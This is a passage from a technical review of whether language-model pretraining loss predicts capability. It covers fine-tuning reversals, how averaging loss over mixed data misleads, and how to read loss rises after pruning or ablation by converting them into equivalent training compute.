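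The second step, from loss on the answer to accuracy, is less reliable because the loss covers only the correct answer and can fall while the model still ranks a wrong answer first. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) reports a similar case on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. One model never did better than guessing, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve.

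### Which changes move the curve?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 saved copies of models and asked what shifts the curve that relates validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) to loss on test answers. They changed one feature at a time, including the model's size, the length of text it could read at once, the tokenizer and several training settings. They also replaced the transformer Llama with Mamba, a design that carries information in a running state instead of using attention. None of these changes moved the curve much, but changing the training text did.

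They also compared individual models of about 420 million weights, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. The table gives losses in nats. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is more general web text. The version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material. ARC-Easy contains easier science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

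| Training text | Design | FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 |

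Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text usually had similar test results, with 10 of the 12 gaps no more than 0.11 nats. The largest gap is on ARC-Easy, where two models with the same loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46 nats. Each comparison involves only one pair of models, so this gap may be noise, but equal loss doesn't guarantee equal results on every test.

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 differ more consistently. Their losses on FineWeb-Edu are almost the same, but the Pile models do better on the science and exam questions and worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. These differences nearly cancel out in the average loss over five tests, which is 4.70 for the Mamba model trained on the Pile and 4.75 for the one trained on C4. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the two models had the same strengths.

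A few models didn't follow the curves even with the training text fixed. Some of these were publicly released models that use the same weights to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into predictions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this might be why they deviated. They also cite other researchers who added layers gradually during training and found that this changed the accuracy that went with a given perplexity. So unusual ways of building a model may still matter, even though the common ones on the list don't.

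In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) slightly relaxed the condition that models be trained on the same text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million weights on samples from a single collection, Dolma-3. Some models saw each document once, some saw it up to 64 times, and others also saw paraphrases written by another language model. The researchers then compared the models' bits per byte on held-out text with two measures of capability. One was average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The other was bits per byte on the correct answers to harder tests, such as mathematics and programming problems, where the accuracy of models this small would have been close to zero or chance.

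On both measures, models of every size and training method fell on a single curve. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once a model's loss is known, knowing how it was trained doesn't help predict its capability. Two averages are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, because an average can hide opposite differences between tests, as it does for the Pile and C4 models above. But the shared curve suggests that repeating or rewording the training text matters much less than replacing it.

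### Equal perplexity, equal capability

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this regularity the perplexity–capability correspondence. They claim that models trained on the same text have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. The claim covers changes in size, architecture, tokenizer and training settings. If it holds, developers could compare two designs by loss alone, using models small enough to train in an hour.

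Most of the evidence that loss predicts capability comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Lourie, Cho and colleagues mainly assume that it does, but they checked one case, comparing two places to put the steps that rescale a transformer's internal vectors. They trained hundreds of models with 4, 34 or 134 million weights and plotted accuracy against loss on several tests easy enough for small models, including ARC-Easy. Both designs followed the same trend.

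They recommend repeating this check in each new experiment, which takes little compute compared with training the models. They also state that changing the training text breaks the correspondence. Their claim that loss "fully captures" capability when the data are fixed is stronger than their evidence. Their own check used easy tests and very small models, and the 0.46-nat gap on ARC-Easy is a counterexample unless it is noise. The evidence supports the weaker claim that equal loss on the same text usually goes with similar results.

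### Why only 39% of tasks scaled predictably

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), seems to contradict all this. Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models in 2024. They found that performance improved smoothly as loss fell, following a simple curve that researchers could extend to larger models, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

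Whether pretraining loss predicts capability is mostly a different question from whether models with equal loss perform equally well. Suppose accuracy on some task falls from 40% to 30% as the loss drops from 3.0 to 2.7, then rises to 60% by a loss of 2.4. Nobody could have predicted the 60% from the first two figures, yet two models with a loss of 2.7 might both score 30%. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform equally well, but they find that this doesn't let researchers predict how well a model with a lower loss will do.

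The noisy tasks are harder to reconcile with the correspondence between loss and capability, since models with about the same loss got scores that varied widely. The scores could differ because the models differ in ability, or just because the tests have too few questions. The 39% describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for all capabilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also show that the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When loss was measured on C4, both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve. When it was measured on a collection of 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. A likely explanation is that C4 contains less code, so those models had a higher loss on code without being any worse at continuing English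 passages. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training text looked better.

Small changes to the tests mattered as well. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, performance rose and fell in the 2024 results but improved steadily in another group's experiments, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's results showed no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the 2024 results because they covered a wider range.

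### The same loss can lead to different results after fine-tuning

The strongest counterexamples come from models that researchers trained further before testing them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) used artificial text, some of it generated by a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats for the grammar text. Most of their models were transformers with 2 to 730 million weights that, like BERT, fill in missing words. The researchers either fine-tuned the models on a new task or trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors.

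They found three ways to get different results from almost the same pretraining loss:

- **Training for longer.** When a model's loss had stopped falling, its accuracy on new tasks kept rising.
- **Using a larger model.** Larger models did better than smaller ones, even when both had nearly reached the lowest possible loss.
- **Changing the training method.** Adding an objective designed to make the model worse at new tasks did so without raising its pretraining loss.

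Loss depends only on the probabilities that a model outputs, but fine-tuning and classifiers work with its internals. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of an imaginary model whose internal vectors are a table of the correct probabilities. Its loss is perfect, but a classifier did worse with these vectors than with those of an ordinary trained model.

Among models with the same loss, those that did better on new tasks also tended to be flatter, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. These results don't transfer directly to ordinary language models, because the differences were clearest near the minimum loss, and Liu and colleagues say that getting that close on real text would take too much computing power. Du and colleagues, who found that model size made no difference at a given loss, tested their models on real text and without fine-tuning.

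There is now similar evidence from more realistic models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. They trained several versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, on the same text, with 140 training tokens for each weight. Only the weight decay differed:

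| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | 13.6 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | Better than with 0.1 |

The model with a weight decay of 1.0 had about 10% higher perplexity than the usual version, but it did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues use the term "plasticity" for this ability to learn from further training. They also trained three sizes of Llama-2 and another group of OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per weight. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and in the fifth it was the same.

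Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay hardly mattered, but they tried only two values, 0.033 and 0.1, and didn't fine-tune their models. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Han, Bordt and colleagues also found that models with lower loss usually had better results after fine-tuning. They treat that correlation as only suggestive because each group had at most ten models.

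Training for longer can cause a similar reversal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved copies of OLMo-1B, an earlier model of similar size. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy did over 2% worse on several standard tests and up to 3% worse at following instructions. It fell to about the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

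Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2% or 3%. They didn't find it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it might appear with more training. The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single training run in which the learning rate changed over time, so they differed in more than the number of tokens. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, they trained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights for each length of training and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate still did more damage to the models that had trained for longer.

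Like loss, a pretrained model's accuracy may become a less useful measure after fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of text and compared their accuracy on 20 tests before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million weights and 0.59 for models with a billion. On some tests, the smaller models that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterwards. Nine mixtures are too few to measure each correlation precisely, but accuracy before fine-tuning seems to be only a moderate guide to accuracy afterwards.

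### What varied, and when did the researchers test the models?

The results fit together fairly well when sorted by these two questions:

| Study | What differed between the models | Fine-tuned before testing? | Did loss predict the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Size, amount of training | No | Yes |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Size, design, tokenizer, training settings | No | Mostly |
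| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Training text | No | Not across different texts |
| Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | No | Yes, on average |
| Lourie, Cho and colleagues | Size, design, training settings | No | Yes, on easy tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Size, amount of training, method | Yes, or used a classifier | Not near the lowest possible loss |
| Han, Bordt and colleagues | Weight decay | Yes | Often, with clear exceptions |
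| Springer and colleagues | Amount of training | Yes | Not for OLMo-1B after long training |

Before fine-tuning, the capability that goes with a given loss depends mainly on the training text. After fine-tuning, it can also depend on the length of training and the training settings, even when the text is the same. Two models can make equally good predictions with quite different weights, so changing those weights, as fine-tuning does, may affect the models differently.

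In the reversals among ordinary language models, either the losses were close or the drop in performance was small. A large gap in loss between two models trained on the same text is still good evidence that the model with the lower loss is more capable, but a gap of 0.01 nats is poor evidence, particularly if someone is going to fine-tune the models.

### None of this covers a damaged model

All these regularities come from unaltered trained models. Ablation alters the model, and none of these studies tested whether a model with neurons removed has the same abilities as an intact model with the same loss.

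There is good reason to doubt that the correspondence between loss and capability holds for ablated models. Models trained on the same text probably learn its patterns in a similar order, but ablation doesn't remove those patterns in reverse order. Successful selective pruning would break the correspondence, because it removes one capability while largely sparing others. When pruned this way, the largest OPT model lost accuracy on code much faster than on general text. An intact model with the same accuracy on general text would probably not be so much worse at code.

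In the experiment closest to ablation among these studies, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small trained models. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Up to a point, longer training still lowered the noisy model's perplexity, because the improvement from training outweighed the extra damage from noise. Beyond that point, more training raised the noisy model's perplexity, and the point came earlier with stronger noise.

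If pruning works the same way, removing a given share of a model's neurons could do more damage just because the model had trained for longer, whether or not it was more modular. This would make it harder to compare separability between old models such as OPT and recent ones, which have usually trained on far more text for their size. But noise changes every weight a little, while ablation removes some parts completely, and Springer and colleagues left pruning to future work. They also measured only perplexity in this experiment, so it can't show which abilities the noisy models had lost. Tests of compressed models, in which developers have removed or simplified parts of a trained network, give more direct evidence on that.

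## How does a loss averaged over mixed data mislead?

How well loss predicts capability depends on the text used to measure the loss, which usually comes from several sources. The Pile, for example, includes web pages, scientific papers and code, and researchers often report only the average loss over all of it. That average can stay the same while a model gets worse at code, and it can make the worse of two models look better. In a pruning test, it can also make a cleanly removed skill look entangled with everything else.

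### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose source $i$ supplies $N_i$ of the $N$ tokens in a text collection, and the model's average loss on that source is $L_i$. Adding up the loss on every token and dividing by $N$ gives the aggregate loss

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{N_i}{N}.$$

If the text stays the same and the model changes, the change in average loss is $\Delta L = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta L_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of source $i$ and $\Delta L_i$ is the change in loss on that source. Each weight depends on how much text was collected from the source, which may have little to do with how much anyone cares about it.

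The tokenizer also affects how much each kind of text counts in the average. Suppose a collection is 10% code and 90% prose by bytes, and the tokenizer averages four bytes per token on prose but only 2.5 on code. Code makes up about 15% of the tokens, so it counts about 1.5 times as much in a loss per token as in bits per byte.

### Gains and losses can cancel out

Take a collection with 90% prose and 10% code. After some change to the model, the loss on prose falls by 0.02 nats and the loss on code rises by 0.18. The aggregate loss changes by

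$$0.9 \times (-0.02) + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.$$

Perplexity on code has risen by about 20%, but the aggregate loss is unchanged. It would be a coincidence for the two changes to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation is just as misleading. If the loss on prose had fallen by 0.03 nats, the aggregate would have fallen by 0.009, which would have looked like a small improvement on both kinds of text.

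The models trained on C4 and the Pile in the previous section come close to a real example. Their average losses over five tests were nearly equal, although one was better at science questions and the other at everyday knowledge.

### A better model can have a higher loss

Model B in this table is better than model A at both prose and code:

| | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Test with 10% code | Test with 50% code |
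|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.44 | 1.80 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.34 | 1.70 |

B's loss is 0.1 nats lower than A's on either test. But if B's developer reports only the test with 10% code and A's developer reports only the test with 50% code, the published losses are 2.34 for B and 1.80 for A. The worse model, A, seems to be ahead by more than half a nat because code is easier to predict than prose and A's test contained more of it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

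Testing both models on the same text prevents the reversal, but it doesn't settle every comparison. Suppose a third model has a loss of 2.5 on prose and 1.2 on code, which makes it better than A at prose and worse at code. Its aggregate loss is lower than A's if code makes up less than a third of the test, and higher if code makes up more. Neither ranking is wrong, but each depends on the chosen share of code, which can't be read from the aggregate loss. Lourie and colleagues similarly found that switching the validation text from C4 to code changed which training text seemed better.

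### Code inside the retain set

In a pruning test, the retain set shouldn't contain the skill that researchers are trying to remove. Suppose pruning raises the loss on code from 1.0 to 3.0 nats and leaves the loss on prose at 2.5. This is perfectly selective. But if 10% of the retain set is code, its loss rises from

$$0.9 \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 2.35 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9 \times 2.5 + 0.1 \times 3.0 = 2.55.$$

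Perplexity on the retain set rises by 22%, which looks like damage to general ability, though all of it comes from code.

The 2023 pruning test had this problem because it left the code in the Pile. The following rough estimate of the effect is a new calculation, not a published result.

The test measured accuracy, which is also a weighted sum. The intact OPT-1.3B predicted 70.5% of code tokens correctly, and 51.3% of tokens in the Pile without its GitHub documents. In a retain set with 10% code, the share of correct predictions that came from code would be

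$$s = \frac{0.1 \times 70.5}{0.1 \times 70.5 + 0.9 \times 51.3} \approx 0.13.$$

This is more than 10% because the model is better at predicting code. Let $x$ be the fraction of its original accuracy that the pruned model keeps on code, and $y$ the fraction that it keeps on prose. If pruning harms the code in both sets equally, the fraction measured on the retain set is

$$y' = (1-s)\,y + s\,x.$$

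Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives $y' - x = (1-s)(y-x)$. Every point on the pruning trajectory therefore ends up 13% closer to the diagonal. The area between the trajectory and the diagonal shrinks by the same proportion, so

$$\text{measured separability} = (1-s) \times \text{true separability}.$$

Even a perfect removal of code would score only 87%, so the 65–75% reported for the larger models would correspond to true values of about 75–86%. That would put these models somewhat above the 67% that the exponential null model predicts for a network without modules. But the estimate uses accuracies from one model, and the null model's figure depends heavily on its assumptions.

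English text in the forget set has the same effect. If a tenth of the accuracy on code came from English comments, the factor would fall from 0.87 to 0.77.

### Contamination changes the score, not the choice of neurons

Researchers choose which neurons to prune by comparing their activity on the two sets, but contamination need not change how the neurons rank. Suppose one neuron is active on 40% of code tokens and 4% of prose tokens, and another is active on 40% and 1%. Their scores on clean data, which are the ratios of these rates, are 10 and 40. If 10% of the retain set is code, the neurons are active on 7.6% and 4.9% of it, and their scores fall to 5.3 and 8.2. The scores are much closer, but the second neuron still ranks first.

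This holds in general for any importance function that is a simple average over tokens. If a neuron's importance is $a$ on code and $b$ on prose, and a fraction $w$ of the retain set is code, its score is

$$\frac{a}{(1-w)\,b + w\,a} = \frac{1}{(1-w)\,\frac{b}{a} + w},$$

which always rises with $a/b$. (This ignores the small constant in the score.) Contamination therefore leaves the order of the neurons unchanged, provided that code activates them in the same way in both sets. The 2023 test ranked feed-forward neurons by how often they were active, so it probably removed much the same neurons that it would have chosen with clean data.

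### How much code was left after filtering?

Pochinkov and Schoots removed most of the code from the Pile by filtering out documents labelled as GitHub, but documents from other sources also contain code. Programming questions on StackExchange often include it, as do web tutorials and some scientific papers. When Pochinkov and colleagues pruned Mistral for GitHub code, the model's performance on StackExchange suffered more than on any other text that wasn't mainly code.

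Suppose 2% of the remaining tokens were code, which is plausible. They would supply 2.7% of the correct predictions, and a true separability of 70% would be measured as 68%. This is consistent with the slight effect that Pochinkov and Schoots expected.

Code left in the Pile after filtering can't explain most of the damage that pruning did to the model's predictions of general text. Pruning the largest OPT model raised its loss by 4.16 nats on code and 0.69 nats on the filtered Pile. For code alone to cause the second rise, about 17% of the filtered text would have to be code, which is more than the Pile contained before filtering. If 2% of the filtered text were code, it would account for only about 0.08 nats of the rise.

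Researchers could replace these estimates with a measurement by marking which tokens in the retain set belong to code and scoring them separately.

### Loss by source in real models

The Paloma benchmark (Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make this kind of separate scoring routine. A more recent comparison shows how large the differences between sources can be. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) describe a contest to design better tests for small language models early in training. They provided some models trained on ordinary web text and others trained on a mixture that was half educational web pages, with about 22% code, 19% mathematical web pages and 10% other curated text.

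They then tracked validation loss on several collections separately. On FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages, the two models' losses were close throughout training and almost indistinguishable early on. On all the other collections the gaps were much larger, often larger than the entire drop in loss during training. Someone who tested the models mostly on FineWeb-Edu would have thought the choice of mixture hardly mattered.

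The test scores were similarly split. The two kinds of model did about equally well on HellaSwag, but the one trained on the scientific mixture did much better on a version of the MMLU exam questions that has the model continue with an answer instead of picking a letter. This is expected, since a model that has seen a lot of code and mathematics should predict them better, but it shows that a difference this large can barely affect the loss on one kind of text.

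Yagoubi and colleagues also warn against comparing raw losses between collections. Each collection has its own typical range of loss, so a model with a loss of 1.0 on code and 2.5 on prose isn't necessarily better at code. Averaging losses across collections makes small changes even harder to interpret.

### Validation text built around capabilities

Measuring loss by source still leaves the question of which sources to use. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, chose them by capability. They sorted 16 benchmarks into six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning. For each domain, they produced validation text in four steps:

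1. A language model extracts the concepts and patterns of reasoning behind the benchmark questions.
2. A search tool finds passages about them in FineWeb, a large collection of web text.
3. A second language model discards passages that aren't relevant.
4. The first model rewrites the rest into new explanations, questions and worked solutions.

This produced about 86,000 texts. A model's loss on each domain's texts serves as a measure of its ability in that domain, and an S-shaped curve converts the loss into a predicted benchmark score.

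The SuperValid loss showed its clearest advantage over ordinary validation loss when the training mixture changed. Sun and colleagues trained a model on two trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. The ordinary loss jumped at the switch, so the curve relating it to benchmark scores in the first half no longer held in the second. The SuperValid loss kept nearly the same relationship to the scores. It also did better across three models with different designs and training mixtures, where the ordinary loss did not track benchmark scores.

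Rewriting the retrieved passages seems to matter. Judging by the mean squared errors for the knowledge domain, the full method typically missed a model's score by about 2.6 percentage points. Using the passages without rewriting them raised the error to 4.8 points. Using the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in raised it to 8.5, so even the text of a test can be a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

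The method is partly circular, because the validation text comes from the same benchmarks whose scores it predicts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may inherit the benchmarks' biases and gaps. They also measured loss per token with each model's own tokenizer, which can distort comparisons between model families. Each domain loss is still an average, so a fall in the knowledge loss could come from history or from chemistry, and opposite changes in the two could cancel out.

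### A small change in the mixture can change what a model learns

The mixture affects the measurement, but it can also change what a model learns, because training minimises a weighted sum of this kind.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in wording that varied each time. They then prompted the model with the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

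A model with 410 million weights memorized almost nothing from biographies when they made up 30% of the training text or less. At 40%, it got about 80% of the facts right. Model size had a similar threshold. With the mixture fixed, small models memorized almost nothing, and slightly larger ones memorized most of the facts. Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million weights was trained on each biography about 3,000 times in a mixture with 20% biographies and still scored close to zero.

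Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the aggregate loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on web text by 0.001 nats or the loss on biographies by 0.003. If a fraction $r$ of the text is biographies, it is better to spend the unit on them only when

$$0.003\,r > 0.001\,(1-r),$$

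which means $r$ must be above 25%. At 24% the best use of the unit is web text, and at 26% it is biographies. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so another unit gains them less there and the threshold is lower.

At the threshold, using capacity for the biographies lowers the aggregate loss as much as using it for the rest of the data. If this explanation is right, the aggregate loss should change smoothly even as the model switches from ignoring the biographies to learning them, while the loss on the biographies alone would show the switch. Gu and colleagues found jumps in validation loss as well as in exact answers, so strict scoring isn't the only cause of the jumps. They found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line from examples mixed into other mathematical text.

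Unlike real facts, these biographies are all equally common and equally hard, so models may learn more gradually from ordinary text. But the result still complicates comparisons of separability between small and large models. A small model may never have learned a skill that is rare in the training text, and pruning would then have nothing to remove.

### From sources to single tokens

Each source is itself a mixture, which can be split further until only individual tokens are left. Two models can have the same average loss but very different losses on individual tokens. For example, a model with a loss of 1.0 on each of two tokens gives each correct token a probability of 37%. A model with losses of 0.1 and 1.9 has the same average but gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90% and 15%, so it predicts the first well and the second poorly.

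Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether this lost detail helps to predict performance. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast a language model's later scores from the early part of its training. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely scores from the model's past scores on a task, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. Its training data came from 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes, 24 training datasets and 66 tasks.

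They then tested it on new runs, some from other model families, after showing it the first 20% of each run. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy for each task. Its predictions were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true average loss at every later stage.

This looks like strong evidence against averaging, but most of the gain has another source. Hu and colleagues also trained one version of NeuNeu that saw only past scores, and another that saw past scores and the average probability over all the validation tokens. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

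| Test | Past scores only | With average probability | With separate token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

An estimated 90% of the improvement over the usual method came from using past scores and a more flexible predictor. The other 10%, or roughly 0.16 points, came from separate token probabilities, which nearly halved the error on HellaSwag and PIQA but made little difference on MMLU.

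Adding the average probability often made the predictions worse than using past scores alone. An ideal predictor could ignore unhelpful information, so the worse predictions probably reflect how the network learned and not only what the average contains. The two versions also processed their inputs differently. The experiment shows that token probabilities contain useful information beyond past scores, but it is weaker evidence that the average adds none.

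### When an average is good enough

Averages have real advantages. They cost almost nothing, because training already produces a loss for every token, and they are much less noisy than their parts. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats. A source that makes up 1% of those tokens has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than many of the differences that researchers care about. (Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the real errors are larger, though comparing two models on the same text cancels some of the noise.)

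Hu and colleagues point out that aggregate loss also tends to follow smooth curves as models grow. This makes the average useful for choosing a learning rate or checking that training is going well. It is also a reasonable way to rank models if they share a training mixture and a test set, and differ in ways that affect loss on most sources in the same direction. The models in the previous section that followed a single curve of score against loss mostly met these conditions.

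Selective pruning is meant to break the last condition. Researchers who prune a model therefore need a separate loss for each source, which they can get from the same run by recording where each token came from. But dividing the text very finely makes false positives more likely. With 20 sources and no real change in any of them, about one would still be expected to show a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

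## How should a rise in loss after ablation be read?

Loss falls so slowly as models grow that a 2% rise after ablation can undo a large part of the training. Yet if researchers ablated the neurons behind one skill and the loss on everything else rose from 2.00 to 2.04 nats, they would probably report that the rest of the model was hardly affected. A large rise can overstate the damage, because a model can give the right tokens much less probability and still have the skill.

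### Converting loss into training compute

One way to judge a rise in loss is to ask how much less training would have had the same effect. On the GPT-3 curve, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is the training compute. If ablation multiplies the loss by $1 + r$, the damaged model has the same loss as an intact model trained with compute $C'$, where

$$\frac{C'}{C} = (1+r)^{-1/0.048} \approx (1+r)^{-20.8}.$$

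An ablation that raises loss by 2% is equivalent to cutting compute by about a third, to 0.66 of the original. A 5% rise is equivalent to a cut of about 64%, to 0.36 of the original.

The answer changes if the equation includes an irreducible loss $E$. Compute then affects only the part of the loss above $E$, which gives

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L' - E}{L - E}\right)^{-1/\beta},$$

where $L$ and $L'$ are the losses before and after ablation and $\beta$ is the exponent for the reducible loss. With the values fitted for Chinchilla, $E = 1.69$ and $\beta = 0.154$, the compute lost depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with:

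| Rise in loss | No irreducible loss | Model starts at 2.50 | Model starts at 2.00 | Model starts at 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 2% | 34% | 32% | 55% | 84% |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 84% | 98% |

The two equations nearly agree for a model at 2.50 nats. For a model at 1.80, only 0.11 nats above the floor, the equation without a floor greatly underestimates the damage. For a small rise, the effective exponent is $\beta(L-E)/L$, which shrinks as the model approaches the floor, so the same percentage rise in loss means more damage to a better model. The last column is only an illustration because the floor is uncertain.

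Some side effects that look negligible in perplexity look larger in compute. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned models to stop them writing toxic comments, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly. Besides the two models described earlier, they pruned 0.5% of the attention neurons in OPT-1.3B, which cut its share of toxic comments from 1.5% to 0.1%. Here is a rough conversion of all three results, using the GPT-3 exponent:

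| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss | Equivalent compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.90 | 7.94 | 0.2% | 5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 18.0 | 18.5 | 0.9% | 18% |
| OPT-1.3B | 16.7 | 17.7 | 2.1% | 35% |

The exponent comes from other models and other text, so these figures could be far from correct. Still, a developer who would accept one extra point of perplexity might not accept losing a third of the training.

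### Who has used this conversion?

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it to judge sparse autoencoders as a method for interpreting GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a model's internal vector with a few features from a very large set, then rebuilds the vector from that description. The researchers replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with a version rebuilt from a set of 16 million features, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

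The usual score compares the rise in loss from using the rebuilt stream with the rise from setting the stream to zero. On this score, the rebuilt version recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Both figures can be right, because zeroing the whole stream raises the loss so much that even a serious rise is a small fraction of it. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. For a model with a loss of 1.73, that is equivalent to losing about 87% of the training compute on the GPT-3 curve.

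*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same measure to a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and the rebuilt versions ranged from 2.72 to 3.02, depending on how the researchers chose which components to keep active. One rebuilt version kept every component active except a remainder trained to matter as little as possible. It recovered about 82% of the pretraining compute.

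They read that figure off the original model's training curve, by finding the point at which that model had the same loss as the damaged one. This method needs no scaling law, but it probably overstates the figure. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which brings the loss down. A half-trained model therefore tends to have a higher loss than one whose training was planned for half the compute, so the damaged model matches a later point on the curve than it should. The paper notes that 82% compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, but the methods replaced different parts of very different models.

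Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, converted the effects of an actual ablation. They used a form of gradient routing to train a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, steering what it learned about biology into one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer. After training, they set those parts to zero. They compared the result with models that had never seen the biology articles, or had seen neither those nor the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss:

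| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation after gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out related articles too | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures are gains, because the filtered models spent the compute they saved on general articles.

The ablation looks very selective, but it accounts for only part of the 99%. The model was already 85% behind on biology before the ablation, because the unusual training had kept it from learning the subject well. A model trained with a looser version of the method gives a fairer picture of the ablation's effect. It was 30% behind on biology before the ablation and 88% behind afterwards.

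The 99% figure also depends on extending a curve beyond the models it was fitted to. Shilov and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each kind of text, with no irreducible loss term, to four models with 34 to 254 million weights. Because they increased the training text in proportion to the weights, the smallest model used about 1.8% of the compute of the largest. A model left with the equivalent of 1% of that compute falls outside the fitted range.

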